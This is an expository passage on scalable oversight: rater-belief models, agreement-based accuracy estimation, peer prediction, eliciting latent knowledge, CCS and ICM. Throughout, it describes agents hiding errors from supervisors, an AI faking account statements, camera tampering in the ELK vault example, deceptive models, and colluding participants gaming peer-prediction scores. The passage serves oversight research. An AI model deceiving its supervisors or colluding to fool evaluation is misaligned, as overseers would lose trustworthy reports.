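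Raters hold different beliefs, so a single B for a whole team would be wrong for many of them. Their beliefs can also change during training. If the scientist discovers that the agent always hides its errors, she will read every short log as a hidden failure, worth −5. She then values the hiding policy at 3, its true value, and prefers open installation, which she values at 3.5. Lang and colleagues prove more generally that if the supervisor knew the agent's policy exactly and reasoned perfectly, her average estimate of its work would be correct even if she observed nothing. They regard this as unrealistic, and the policy keeps changing during training. But the result suggests that designers can reduce the error by telling raters how the current agent tends to behave.

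Modeling beliefs about facts takes fewer normative assumptions than modeling values, because everybody can agree on whether CUDA is installed. Designers can stage installations in which they know what happened, show raters the logs and ask how likely each one is to hide a failure. This is calibration, as with the dieter who played for points, and it makes a similar assumption, that people read real logs the way they read staged ones.

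### Showing the supervisor more, or asking her later

Letting the supervisor see more removes the need to model what she missed. If the log recorded the commands as well as their output, the scientist could look for the characters that discard error messages. But such a log might run to thousands of lines, and reading it all would take a lot of work. Lang and colleagues point to work by Mallen and Belrose on combining a few reliable evaluations that take a lot of effort with many unreliable ones that take little. Other options are to ask the agent what it knows about the outcome or to give the supervisor an AI assistant, but in either case she might not be able to trust the answer.

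She could also give her feedback later, when the consequences are known. In the model above, waiting replaces one observation with several. Suppose the scientist with the clean log waits a week and uses the software before she rates the agent, so she knows whether the installation succeeded. Under the first return function she gives 10 to a success and −10 to a concealed failure. Under the second she gives 5 and 10. One rating of each outcome is therefore enough to tell the functions apart, without knowing that she would have guessed an 80% chance of success.

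Waiting helps the scientist only if the outcomes she confuses have consequences she can tell apart. It would solve the NumPy problem, because the first program that needs NumPy will either run or fail. It would not fully solve the CUDA problem. The short log can mean that the agent stopped after installing the drivers or that it hid a failure. CUDA is missing in both cases, so a program that needs it will crash either way, and she still won't know whether the agent hid anything.

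An agent that keeps working while its supervisor waits to judge it can also affect what she eventually sees. Lang and colleagues assume that observations depend only on the state of the environment, and they mention an AI system managing someone's savings as a case their model leaves out. If the system also writes the account statements, it can report gains that don't exist, and a client who waits a year before judging it will only have more false statements.

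Some consequences also come too late to be useful as labels. The pension-fund analyst could wait to rate the battery report until she can compare its forecast with actual prices, but that would take ten years, and the fund has to decide whether to invest long before then.

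## Checking raters against one another

The fund that can't wait ten years for battery prices can still ask two more analysts to read the report. Their votes can contain evidence about the right answer even if none of them knows it. If the analysts make their mistakes independently, the truth is the main reason they would agree, so an analyst who seldom agrees with the others is probably the least reliable. A statistician can estimate how often each analyst is right from their rates of agreement over many reports.

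### Estimating error rates without an answer key

*Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) develops a method of this kind for medical records, where a patient's true response may be unknown. The model treats the true answer as a hidden variable and gives each rater a table of error rates. For the battery reports, the table would show how often an analyst approves a sound report and how often she approves an unsound one.

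If we knew which reports were sound, we could count each analyst's errors. If we knew the error rates, we could calculate how likely each report is to be sound. We know neither, so the expectation-maximisation (EM) algorithm alternates between the two calculations:

1. Guess which reports are sound, for example by majority vote.
2. Treat the guesses as correct, and calculate each analyst's error rates and the share of reports that are sound.
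3. Use those figures to calculate the probability that each report is sound.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, counting each report in proportion to its probability, until the figures stop changing.

Suppose the loop ends by estimating that three analysts are right 90%, 80% and 70% of the time, on sound and unsound reports alike, and that half the reports are sound. The first analyst approves a new report and the other two reject it, so a majority vote would reject it. These votes have a probability of 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.054 if the report is sound and 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.056 if it isn't, so the report has a 49% chance of being sound.

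Multiplying the three probabilities is valid only if the analysts' votes are independent once we know whether the report is sound. *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019) calls this the key assumption of the model. The loop can also settle on the wrong figures, because it is guaranteed to reach only a local maximum, as *Estimating the Accuracies of Multiple Classifiers Without Labeled Data* (Jaffe, Nadler and Kluger, 2014) points out. At a local maximum, no small change to the error rates would fit the votes better, but a very different set might. According to *Crowdsourcing via Annotator Co-occurrence Imputation and Provable Symmetric Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (2021), nobody understood in 1979 when the votes determine the error rates. Later work answered this for several cases, the simplest of which needs only a little algebra.

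### Recovering three accuracies from agreement

Suppose each rater is equally accurate on sound and unsound reports. Two raters with accuracies p₁ and p₂ agree when both are right or both are wrong:

a₁₂ = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

For accuracies of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, the three pairs agree 74%, 66% and 62% of the time. To work backwards from these figures, let d = 2p − 1, which is 0 for a rater who guesses and 1 for one who is always right. The formula then becomes 2a₁₂ − 1 = d₁d₂, which gives three equations:

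d₁d₂ = 0.48, d₁d₃ = 0.32, d₂d₃ = 0.24

Multiplying the first two and dividing by the third gives d₁² = 0.64, so d₁ is 0.8 and the first rater's accuracy is 0.9. The other two accuracies are then 0.8 and 0.7, and nobody had to check any reports to find them.

Two raters would not be enough to determine their accuracies, because an agreement rate of 74% fits accuracies of 0.9 and 0.8 but also accuracies of about 0.85 each. Adding a third rater who guesses doesn't help, because he agrees with each of the others half the time, which makes two of the three products zero and leads to division by zero.

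Jaffe and colleagues solve the general case, in which raters may be better at recognising sound reports than unsound ones, and the two kinds need not be equally common. They use covariances between pairs of raters instead of agreement rates, and covariances among three raters at a time to estimate how common each label is. The estimation errors shrink in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of reports, so halving the errors takes four times as many reports.

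The equation d₁² = 0.64 has a second solution, d₁ = −0.8, which makes the three accuracies 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. Raters this bad agree exactly as often as the good ones. For the first two, the agreement rate is again 0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.74. More data cannot exclude this solution, so Jaffe and colleagues assume that more than half of the raters are better than chance.

This assumption is much weaker than independence. It requires only that the average of a rater's accuracy on the two kinds of item be above chance. The experts who checked the AI ratings of teaching videos caught only 44% of the planted errors but accepted 90% of the correct outputs, so their average was 67%, well above chance.

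### When raters share a mistake

Suppose half the reports are long, and length has nothing to do with whether they are sound. Three raters approve long reports and reject short ones, and they follow this rule 90%, 80% and 70% of the time. The pairs agree on 74%, 66% and 62% of the reports, as before, and the algebra again gives accuracies of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7. But these are the raters' accuracies at detecting length, and all three judge soundness correctly only half the time.

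If 60% of long reports and 40% of short ones were sound, the first rater's true accuracy would be 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.58, but the method would still estimate 0.9. With four or more raters, a statistician can check whether different trios give the same estimate for the same rater, which might expose two raters who copy each other. The check can't detect a cue that everyone follows, because the raters' departures from the cue are independent of one another.

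Chen, Rambachan and Tamer (2026), in *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts*, show that without the assumption of independence, the votes don't determine what share of items have a positive label, such as the share of reports that are sound. Sound and unsound reports could receive exactly the same mixture of votes, so any share from 0 to 100% fits the data. Assuming that sound reports get at least as many approvals as unsound ones does not narrow the range, because the two could still be equal.

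What does narrow it is a check from outside. Suppose auditors redo the research behind a sample of reports, and establish that the panel approves at least 80% of sound reports and rejects at least 70% of unsound ones. If the panel approves 60% of all reports, the share θ that is sound must satisfy

(0.6 + 0.7 − 1) / 0.7 ≤ θ ≤ 0.6 / 0.8,

which puts it between 43% and 75%. The range is wide, but it holds however the raters' errors are related. Recording which rater cast each vote can narrow it further. When Chen and colleagues studied three LLMs that labelled text as toxic or not, using each model's own error rates made the range about half as wide as counting votes did.

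How often raters share errors depends on who they are. *Ranking and combining multiple predictors without labeled data* (2013) suggests that errors may be nearly independent among advisers who haven't communicated, or among algorithms that use different designs or sources of information. The errors of LLM judges seem far from independent. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that all nine judges on a panel were wrong on 51 items, about 5% of the items, when independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case.

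Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested five open-weight models with two styles of prompt each, which made ten judges, on pairs of responses with reference labels. The average correlation ρ between two judges' errors was about 0.21. A standard formula converts this into an effective number of independent judges:

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) = 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.206) ≈ 3.5

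More accurate judges were not more independent. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right on 91% to 93% of the pairs, but they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. Adjusting for how difficult weaker models found the pairs hardly changed the correlation between frontier models' errors on this dataset. Judges from different companies shared about as many errors as judges from the same company.

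A higher effective number doesn't necessarily make a panel more accurate, however. Adding five weaker models to six frontier ones doubled the effective number from 1.9 to 3.8, and the larger panel's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time. The panel of GPT, Claude and Grok had an effective number of only 1.4 but was right 93.3% of the time. Weak judges add independent evidence, but they also make more errors. The effective number is more useful for deciding how much to trust a vote than for choosing the judges.

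Some methods try to model the shared errors. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) adds links between judges to discount agreement that comes from a common prompt or weakness. This can help when only some of the judges share an error. If all of them do, there are no votes free of the error to compare against. More elaborate models can also make the results worse. *Minimax Optimal Convergence Rates for Estimating Ground Truth from Crowdsourced Labels* (2013) notes that Dawid and Skene's estimator is sensitive to a wrong model, whereas majority voting is robust. Hossain and colleagues used a small set of trusted labels to choose between majority voting and more specialised rules, and the procedure chose plain majority voting on all eight of their external factuality datasets.

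### Teachers who differ in expertise

Reward learning has this problem too, because the comparison model assumes that every supervisor has the same reliability β. *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers* (2023) gives each teacher a different β and chooses which teacher to ask, but it assumes that every β is known in advance.

Without that knowledge, agreement can at least show which teacher is more reliable. Suppose a chemist prefers battery report A to B 88% of the time and an accountant prefers it 73% of the time. The log-odds are about 2 and 1, so if both have the same values, the chemist's β is twice the accountant's. As with a single supervisor, the votes don't determine either β on its own. They also don't show that the chemist is twice as good a judge, because she might be following a shared preference for long reports more consistently.

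*The Expertise Problem* (2022) makes β depend on the question as well as on the teacher. The chemist may be very reliable about electrolytes but little better than chance about subsidies. The learning system can't observe these reliabilities directly, so it must learn whom to ask about each topic while it learns the reward function. This requires enough comparisons on every topic.

If β has to be guessed, a low guess is safer. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) found that overestimating β is particularly harmful, including for teachers whose errors don't follow the Boltzmann model, and that inferring β from the data helps to avoid this. This may be because a higher β gives each vote more weight. Suppose A is either one unit better or one unit worse than B. A single vote for A multiplies the odds that A is better by exp(β), which is 2.7 when β = 1 and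 148 when β = 5. If the system wrongly assigns a teacher the higher value, one mistaken vote from that teacher can outweigh several correct votes from teachers assigned a lower β.

Checking raters against one another assumes that they all share one reward function. If an accountant votes differently from the chemists because she wants something different, her votes will look like errors.

### Reports on a state from elsewhere

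Raters can also share an error because they all judge from the same place. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) study this in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, for an agent whose reward signal may be wrong in some states. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent learns a state's reward only while in that state, so a household robot whose signal is falsely high in the shower will never see evidence against the high reading. But if it can ask a person in the kitchen how good it is for the robot to shower, it gets a report from a place where the signal works.

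Everitt and colleagues call this decoupled feedback. Suppose the agent knows that at most q states corrupt the reports it receives there. It can learn a state's true reward by observing it from either one state it knows to be uncorrupted or more than 2q states. With q = 1, three states are enough, because at most one report is wrong and the other two give the true reward.

The smallest example has two states, each with a reward of 0 or 1, and at most one of them corrupts reports. From both states, the agent sees a reward of 0 for the first and 1 for the second. These values must be correct, because both states would have to be corrupt for either value to be wrong. An ordinary agent sees only the reward of the state it is in, so it sees 0 in the first state and 1 in the second. Either reading might be corrupt, so it can't rule out that both rewards are 0 or that both are 1.

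This result does not assume that errors are independent. The corrupt reports will be outvoted even if they all give the same false value. But someone has to supply the limit q, and the reports from uncorrupted states have to be exactly right. Without some such limit, the agent cannot distinguish a world with no corruption from one in which every state is corrupt in a consistent way.

The idea applies to the AI system that manages someone's savings and writes the account statements. The client could ask the bank for its own records, which would expose invented gains unless the system can alter those records too. Cross-checking works less well for a biased supervisor, such as an analyst who overrates long reports in every office she works in. Everitt and colleagues consider the limit on corrupt states natural for faulty sensors, since a sensor's errors depend on where the agent is, but suggest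 that irrational people probably call for different assumptions.

### Paying for honest reports

The discussion so far has taken the raters' votes as given. But people may vote differently if they know their votes will be checked against other people's. Suppose an analyst thinks a report is unsound and expects 75% of her colleagues to approve it. If the fund pays her for agreeing with them, she can expect to earn more by approving it too. Researchers who study peer prediction look for payment rules that make honesty the best choice even without an answer key.

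One such rule is the Bayesian Truth Serum, which Drazen Prelec proposed in 2004. Each person gives an answer and also predicts how common each answer will be. An answer earns a high score if it is more common than people predicted. If 40% of the analysts reject the report and the average prediction was 25%, each of them scores ln(0.40 / 0.25) = 0.47. The other 60% approve it, but the average prediction was 75%, so each of them scores ln(0.60 / 0.75) = −0.22, even though they are the majority. A second score rewards accurate predictions.

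Someone who rejects the report can count her own reaction as evidence that rejection is common, which her colleagues cannot. She should therefore expect the group to underestimate how many people agree with her. This applies whichever view she holds, so under the rule her true view is the best answer to give. The argument requires a large group whose members start from the same beliefs and update them rationally.

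### Source, target and expert

Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, adapt peer prediction to language models. A separate model makes the predictions, so the participants only have to answer the question. In each round, one participant is the source and another is the target. The separate model, called the expert, estimates the probability of the target's answer twice, before and after reading the source's answer. The source's score is

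log P(target's answer | source's answer) − log P(target's answer).

If the expert raises the probability of the target's answer from 0.2 to 0.5 after reading the source's answer, the source scores ln(0.5 / 0.2) = 0.92. If the probability falls to 0.1 instead, the source scores −0.69. Participants take turns in both roles, and each participant's final score is their average score as a source. They don't know which role they have when they answer.

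The expert never has to judge which answer is better, so it can be much weaker than the participants. In Qiu and colleagues' implementation, the expert's prompt shows three questions with answers from two students, Alice and Bob, then a fourth question with only Alice's answer. A program measures how much probability the expert gives to Bob's actual answer.

For example, if the raters with accuracies of 0.9 and 0.8 honestly answer a yes-or-no question on which both answers are equally likely, they agree 74% of the time. An expert that knows this raises the probability of the target's answer from 0.5 to 0.74 when the two answers match and lowers it to 0.26 when they don't. The source then scores ln(0.74 / 0.5) = 0.39 for a match and ln(0.26 / 0.5) = −0.65 for a mismatch.

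| What the participants do | How often the answers match | Source's average score |
|---|---|---|
| Both are honest | 74% | 0.12 |
| The source guesses at random | 50% | −0.13 |
| The source reverses its answers | 26% | −0.38 |
| Both reverse their answers | 74% | 0.12 |

The first theorem assumes that all participants and experts have the same prior beliefs about how everyone's answers are related. If they do, everyone answering honestly is a Bayesian Nash equilibrium, meaning that nobody can expect to gain by changing strategy alone. This equilibrium also gives each of them at least as high an expected payoff as any other equilibrium.

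The proof rests on a fact about information. When everybody is honest, the source's expected score equals the mutual information I between its answer and the target's, which measures how much one answer reduces uncertainty about the other. Let Aₛ and Aₜ be the two participants' personal answers, and let σ be any rule that turns a personal answer into a report. Then

I(Aₛ; Aₜ) ≥ I(σ(Aₛ); Aₜ).

Processing an answer can't add information to it, so lies and vague answers can't score higher than honest ones. The experts earn a separate reward based on the logarithm of the probability they gave to each answer. This reward is highest on average when they report the probabilities they believe.

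In this theorem, a participant is "honest" if it reports its personal answer, whether or not that answer is true.

### When the participants have different beliefs

Qiu and colleagues call the shared prior unrealistic because people have different lives and developers train models on different data. Their second theorem allows beliefs to differ, as long as participants and experts are representative samples of the same population and the differences are not too extreme. It also changes the score slightly by averaging the experts' probabilities before taking the logarithm. With enough participants and experts, honesty is an approximate equilibrium, in which nobody can gain more than a small amount ε by deviating. Having many experts helps because a lie designed to exploit one expert's beliefs is less useful when many others also score it.

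The theorem holds with probability 1 − δ if the number of participants n and the number of experts m are both at least

16(I₀ + L₀)/ε × log((I₀ + L₀)/ε + |A|/δ).

I₀ limits how strongly one answer can be evidence for another, L₀ limits how much beliefs can differ, and |A| is the number of possible answers. If I₀ and L₀ are both 1, ε is 0.1, δ is 0.05 and there are four possible answers, the formula requires 320 × ln(100), or about 1,470, participants and the same number of experts. If an answer can be any text of up to about a thousand characters, the formula requires about 1.6 million of each. An ε of 0.1 is not very demanding, because honesty earned only 0.12 in the example above. The proof refers to a version of the condition with ε² in place of ε, which would raise the numbers further. Smaller groups may still work, since the condition is sufficient but not necessary, but the theorem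 doesn't explain the results of experiments with four participants and one expert.

### Experiments with weak experts

For their training experiment, Qiu and colleagues collected 37,079 questions from 85 domains, including mathematics, medicine and law. They removed the multiple-choice options and hid the answer key from the method. Four copies of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters answered the questions, and one of them was instructed to deceive. The only expert was SmolLM, with 135 million parameters.

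They first made a Llama model less accurate by training it on 50,000 deceptive answers. They then tried to repair it with direct preference optimization on 120,000 pairs of answers, each with one high and one low peer-prediction score. This recovered most of the lost accuracy and worked better than having an LLM judge choose the better answer, whether the judge was the same tiny model or Mistral, with 7 billion parameters. The same training had little effect on an ordinary Llama model, so the experiment supports using peer prediction to undo deceptive training, but not yet to make an ordinary model more truthful.

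When used for evaluation, peer prediction tended to rank the Llama models by size, with the 405-billion-parameter model first. Qiu and colleagues also tested whether scores could separate honest from deceptive copies of the same model. LLM judges did worse than random guessing when the deceptive model was 5 to 20 times their size, whereas peer prediction still worked at size ratios above 100. Peer prediction generally resisted deception better as the expert became weaker relative to the participants.

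They explain this with a courtroom analogy. An informant's honesty makes little difference to a juror who can work out what happened alone, but a large difference to one who can't and has to rely on the informant.

However, a strong expert can be worse than useless. The next table shows the correlation between an evaluator's scores and the correctness of individual answers, for participants with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters.

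| Size of the expert or judge (parameters) | Peer prediction | LLM judge |
|---|---|---|
| 135 million | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 360 million | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| 0.5 billion | 0.19 | −0.02 |
| 1 billion | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| 3 billion | −0.04 | 0.19 |
| 7 billion | −0.16 | 0.24 |

Qiu and colleagues say these correlations are small because they compare a continuous score with a yes-or-no outcome. That can't explain why some are negative. With the largest expert, correct answers tended to receive lower scores than incorrect ones.

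When an expert model scored an honest and a deceptive copy of the same participant model, the honest copy got the higher score on 44% to 81% of questions, depending on which expert and participant the researchers paired. One of the best results came from a 7-billion-parameter expert scoring 1.5-billion-parameter participants. Qiu and colleagues recommend trying several experts on tasks with known answers and keeping the one that works best. This is sensible, but the method then needs some ground truth, and the choice of expert has to carry over to questions that have none.

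### Collusion, shared errors and relabelled answers

When both participants reverse their answers, as in the last row of the earlier table, they score the same as when both are honest. This is consistent with the theorem, which only proves that no equilibrium scores higher than honesty. If all participants swap "sound" and "unsound", and the expert has learned to expect it, a participant who goes back to honest answers will score lower, so reversal is also an equilibrium. This is the same ambiguity as the one between accuracies of 0.9 and 0.1, and the scores can't resolve it for the same reason. In practice, an expert that takes words in their usual sense should make a complete reversal unlikely, and participants that start out honest have no reason to switch together.

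Collusion is a more serious problem. In the theorem, what a participant reports can depend only on its personal answer, but suppose the participants instead agree to approve every report with an odd number of pages. An expert that hasn't noticed the rule gives each answer a probability of 0.5. But it can see from earlier questions that the source and the target always match, so after reading the source's answer it is nearly certain of the target's. The source scores close to ln(1 / 0.5) = 0.69, almost six times the honest raters' score. Strong participants may find it easy to agree on rules that a weak expert won't notice.

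Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that their theorems don't cover collusion. They also varied the number of deceptive participants in a group of four. With Mistral as the expert, deceptive participants scored lower than honest ones when they were in the minority and higher when they made up half the group or more. With the smaller SmolLM expert, honest answers still did better in an evenly divided group, and the results were mixed when three of the four participants were deceptive. The deceptive participants were told to write false but convincing answers, which is different from agreeing on the same false answer. A group that did coordinate could be harder to detect.

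Models that learned the same mistake will report it honestly, predict one another's answers well and earn high scores. To check that their results didn't depend on similarity between the models, Qiu and colleagues repeated the experiments with participants from different model families. They also used the model that had learned to mislead evaluators in Wen and colleagues' RLHF experiments. Weaker experts again did better in both tests. But models from different families can still share mistakes, as Hossain and colleagues found for frontier judges from different companies.

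### From factual questions to value judgments

Some value judgments depend on facts that no one person fully knows. For example, residents of the mining region might accept a new mine if they knew how it would affect their water. A geologist, a doctor and a farmer each know something relevant. Their honest answers are all evidence about the same thing, so each should help predict the others. The right answer is hidden, as in the factual experiments, and peer prediction could plausibly help if the three haven't all been misled by the same article.

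There is no correct weighting to discover for the analysts whose view of electricity and mining depends on which they read about first. One analyst's vote would still help predict the vote of another who had the same reading list, so everyone could be honest and earn a positive score anyway.

Honest reports are still useful for subjective questions, where the aim is to learn what people really think, and Prelec intended the Bayesian Truth Serum for these. But suppose a developer uses the scores to train a model, and nine participants share an outlook while a tenth has values unrelated to theirs. Her answers don't help predict anyone else's, so her average score is about zero while the others' is positive. She can't gain by lying, which is all the theorem guarantees, but training the model to prefer high-scoring answers to low-scoring ones will move it away from her values. Dawid and Skene's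 method would similarly count her disagreements with the others as errors.

Nobody can check peer prediction against an answer key where values are undetermined, but its results on different subjects are not encouraging. Qiu and colleagues found that the correlation between average peer-prediction scores and accuracy was 0.80 across domains in mathematics, 0.02 in the humanities, and −0.56 in general knowledge. They suggest that the method resists deception better in scientific subjects because participants' prior beliefs differ less there. If they are right, questions about values should be even harder for the method, since people differ more about them.

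LLM judges also become less accurate on questions that involve values. Hossain and colleagues tested the panel of GPT, Claude and Grok on 300 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset of safety preferences. The three models averaged 71% accuracy, compared with 92% on the general dataset, and their majority vote was slightly less accurate, at 68%. The correlation between their errors was 0.60. An "error" here means disagreement with the dataset's label, so we can't tell from the votes alone whether the three models share a mistake about safety or a view of it that the labellers don't hold.

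## Drawing labels from the model's own knowledge

No way of weighting votes can correct a mistake that all the raters share. But the agent that wrote the battery report opened the source behind the wrong cost figure, which the analyst never did. The agent's network may therefore contain information that would expose the mistake, if someone could extract it.

Several methods rest on the premise that a trained model may already represent the right answer better than the supervisor can label it. If the model already knows what a well-sourced figure is, for example, labels only have to pick out that concept from the many others it has learned, rather than teach it, though even this turns out to be hard.

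### Two reporters that fit the same labels

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) explains the difficulty with an imaginary vault. An AI system guards a diamond by operating machinery too complicated for its owners to follow. One part of the system, the predictor, takes a plan and predicts what the vault's camera will show. People judge the predicted videos, and the system carries out plans whose videos look good. A plan that replaces the diamond with a fake or tampers with the camera can pass this test.

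The predictor can predict the video correctly only if its calculations somehow take the tampering into account. The owners could therefore add a second output, the reporter, which uses those calculations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" People can answer such questions reliably only for plans simple enough to follow, including clumsy attempts at tampering, so the owners can train the reporter on those.

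Two different reporters would do well in this training. A direct translator converts the predictor's model of the vault into human terms. For example, if the predictor tracks what is at each point in space, the translator finds the diamond's position and reports whether it is inside the vault. A human simulator takes the predicted video and works out what a person watching it would believe.

| What happens | What the camera shows | Direct translator | Human simulator | Person's label |
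|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Diamond | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes the diamond in plain view | Empty pedestal | No | No | No |
| A thief takes the diamond and tampers with the camera | Diamond | No | Yes | Yes |

When people understand what happened, the direct translator and the human simulator both match every label, so the training data don't favour either. Mistaken labels favour the human simulator. If 10 out of 1,000 labels are wrong because the person was fooled, the direct translator disagrees with those 10, while the human simulator matches all 1,000. A human simulator wouldn't help the scientist with the short installation log, because it would only repeat what she had already concluded from the log.

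Christiano and colleagues want a strategy that works in the worst case, so they reject any strategy as soon as they can describe a coherent situation in which it fails. They don't claim that training would produce the human simulator, and they find it plausible at first sight that direct translation is the more natural solution.

Developers who can accept a method that usually works have some reason for hope. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* describes models trained to make systematic errors whenever "Bob" appeared in the prompt. Linear probes, which are simple formulas that compute an answer from a network's internal activations, usually found the correct answer even when the model's output was wrong. However, the best probes were trained on labelled examples, so somebody still had to know some of the answers.

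### Searching for a consistent answer

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to find such a probe without labels. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), uses the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true or both be false:

1. Turn each yes-or-no question into a pair of texts, one answering "Yes" and the other "No".
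2. Run the model on both texts and record its activations.
3. Subtract the average activations of all the "Yes" texts from each "Yes" text, and do the same for the "No" texts. This largely removes the difference that comes from the words themselves.
4. Fit a probe that turns the activations for each text into a probability that the text is true.

Let p⁺ be the probability for the "Yes" text and p⁻ the probability for the "No" text. Fitting the probe means minimising the average, over all the questions, of

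(p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + min(p⁺, p⁻)².

The first term is the consistency loss, which is zero when the two probabilities add up to one. A probe could achieve that by giving 0.5 to everything, so the second term, the confidence loss, penalises probabilities near 0.5. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 give a total loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05. Probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5 give a loss of 0.25, and probabilities of 1 and 0 give a loss of zero.

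With 2022 models, CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy across ten datasets, compared with 67.2% for asking the models directly and 83.7% for a probe trained on the correct labels. Starting prompts with several wrongly answered questions reduced the accuracy of one model's direct answers from 80.4% to 70.9%, but CCS stayed above 80%.

In CCS, the supervisor doesn't label any examples, but she supplies the questions and the wording of the prompts. Someone also has to determine which side of the probe means "true", since a probe with true and false reversed can reach the same loss. Panels of raters had the same ambiguity, between accuracies of 0.9 and 0.1. Burns and colleagues scored both versions against the correct answers and reported the higher accuracy, although they also describe a way to choose between the versions without labels in principle.

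### Other features can be just as consistent

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, prove that any yes-or-no property of the questions can satisfy both conditions. For example, let h be 1 if a question has an even number of words and 0 if it has an odd number. Now suppose a probe gives p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h. Its loss is

(h − (1 − (1 − h)))² + min(h, 1 − h)² = 0,

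because h is always either 0 or 1. The proof doesn't establish that training would find this probe, or even that a linear probe could express it. It does mean that if CCS finds the truth, the reason lies in what is prominent in the activations, because the loss itself doesn't favour truth over any other property.

Their experiments show that the most prominent feature can easily be the wrong one. When they added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of prompts about movie reviews, CCS and similar methods fell to chance accuracy (50%) at telling positive reviews from negative ones, and many of the CCS probes identified the added word perfectly. In a more realistic version, the prompt described Alice as an expert on reviews and included her opinion, which the researchers had chosen at random. The probes learned to predict that opinion. The activations still distinguished positive reviews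 from negative ones, but less prominently.

In another test, the prompt described Alice's general attitude without giving her verdict on any text. Almost half of the CCS probes learned her opinion on the texts that attitude covered. These probes differed from the others only in their random starting values, so someone who ran the method once could easily have got the wrong kind of probe.

Like the human simulator, a probe that tracks Alice's opinion predicts a person's judgment instead of the truth. A capable model that has learned from human writing probably represents what people would say about a research report, and their opinion is as consistent under negation as the truth. The consistency condition may not have contributed much to CCS anyway. Farquhar and colleagues cite an analysis by Emmons, which found that taking the direction in which the pairs of activations vary most was 97–98%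 as effective as CCS.

### Labels that predict one another

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, add a stronger requirement. Their algorithm, Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), looks for a set of labels that the model can predict from one another. If D is the dataset and example xᵢ has label yᵢ, the mutual predictability of the labels is

P(D) = Σᵢ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, all the other labelled examples).

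The model provides each probability after reading the other labelled examples in its prompt. The algorithm also calculates I(D), which counts contradictory pairs of labels, once in each order. An example of a contradiction is labelling both "A is better than B" and "B is better than A" as true. The score for the whole set is

U(D) = αP(D) − I(D),

where α is a weight that Wen and colleagues initially set to 50.

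They illustrate the idea with four claims about what is more harmless: lying than honesty, honesty than lying, cheating on a program's tests than writing correct code, and writing correct code than cheating. Here are some invented probabilities:

| Labels | Probability of each label given the others | Contradiction penalty | Score U |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty and correct code are more harmless | 0.9 | 0 | −21 |
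| Honesty and cheating are more harmless | 0.3 | 0 | −241 |
| All four claims are true | 0.95 | 4 | −14 |

Mutual predictability easily rules out the labels that favour honesty in one case and cheating in the other. But calling everything true is even more predictable than the sensible labelling, and the penalty is too small to make up for it. Wen and colleagues similarly found that maximising the score alone left many contradictions, so the algorithm also repairs them directly:

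1. Label a few examples at random, typically eight, and repair any contradictions.
2. Pick another example, which may already have a label.
3. Give it the label that the model considers most probable in view of the others.
4. If this creates a contradiction, try the consistent labels for the two examples involved and keep the best-scoring pair.
5. Accept the change if it raises U. If it lowers U, accept it with a probability that depends on the size of the drop and decreases as the search goes on.
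6. Return to step 2.

With the researchers' settings, a change that lowers U by 2 has an 82% chance of being accepted at the first step and about a 21% chance at the thousandth. Accepting some bad changes early helps the search move away from its random starting labels. When they deliberately started with every label wrong on one benchmark, final accuracy dropped only moderately.

The next table gives the accuracy of Llama 3 models fine-tuned on ICM's labels, according to the paper as it stood in January 2026. The comparison labels are correct answers, except on Alpaca, a dataset of paired chatbot responses, where each label comes from one person.

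| Task | Comparison labels | ICM's labels | CCS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking solutions to maths problems (GSM8K) | 78.1% | 77.0% | 67.0% |
| Spotting common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 92.0% | 90.9% | 63.0% |
| Choosing the more helpful and harmless response (Alpaca) | 65.5% | 68.0% | 53.0% |
| Telling which of two blog posts a man wrote | 80.5% | 79.7% | – |

On Alpaca, "accuracy" means agreement with the majority of four people, so ICM predicted the majority view slightly better than training on individual people's labels did. The blog posts are the best evidence for this approach's premise. Human annotators were right about them only 60% of the time, so the model had learned something it could not have learned from their labels.

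ICM's labels also worked better than labels with the same number of errors placed at random. *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) found the same when predicting the views of different groups of people. On a survey of global opinion, accuracy was 71.7% using examples with ICM's labels and 71.2% using examples with the true answers. Labels that were as accurate as ICM's but less coherent did worse. Results varied widely between countries. Predictions improved substantially for Turkey and Jordan, showed no significant gain for Nigeria and Russia, and got worse for Brazil. One possible explanation for the decline is that the model's picture of Brazilian opinion is coherent but inaccurate, which ICM could not detect.

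The supervisor still has to provide the examples, a rule for recognising contradictions and a description of the concept. The description works only if the model already associates it with the concept the supervisor means. Wen and colleagues demonstrated this by pretending to prefer poems that mention the sun and asking ICM to label which of two poems was better. ICM did no better than guessing, because the model's idea of a good poem had nothing to do with the sun. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) points out that the method also suits only questions with a few possible answers, such as multiple choice.

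### An assistant trained without human preference labels

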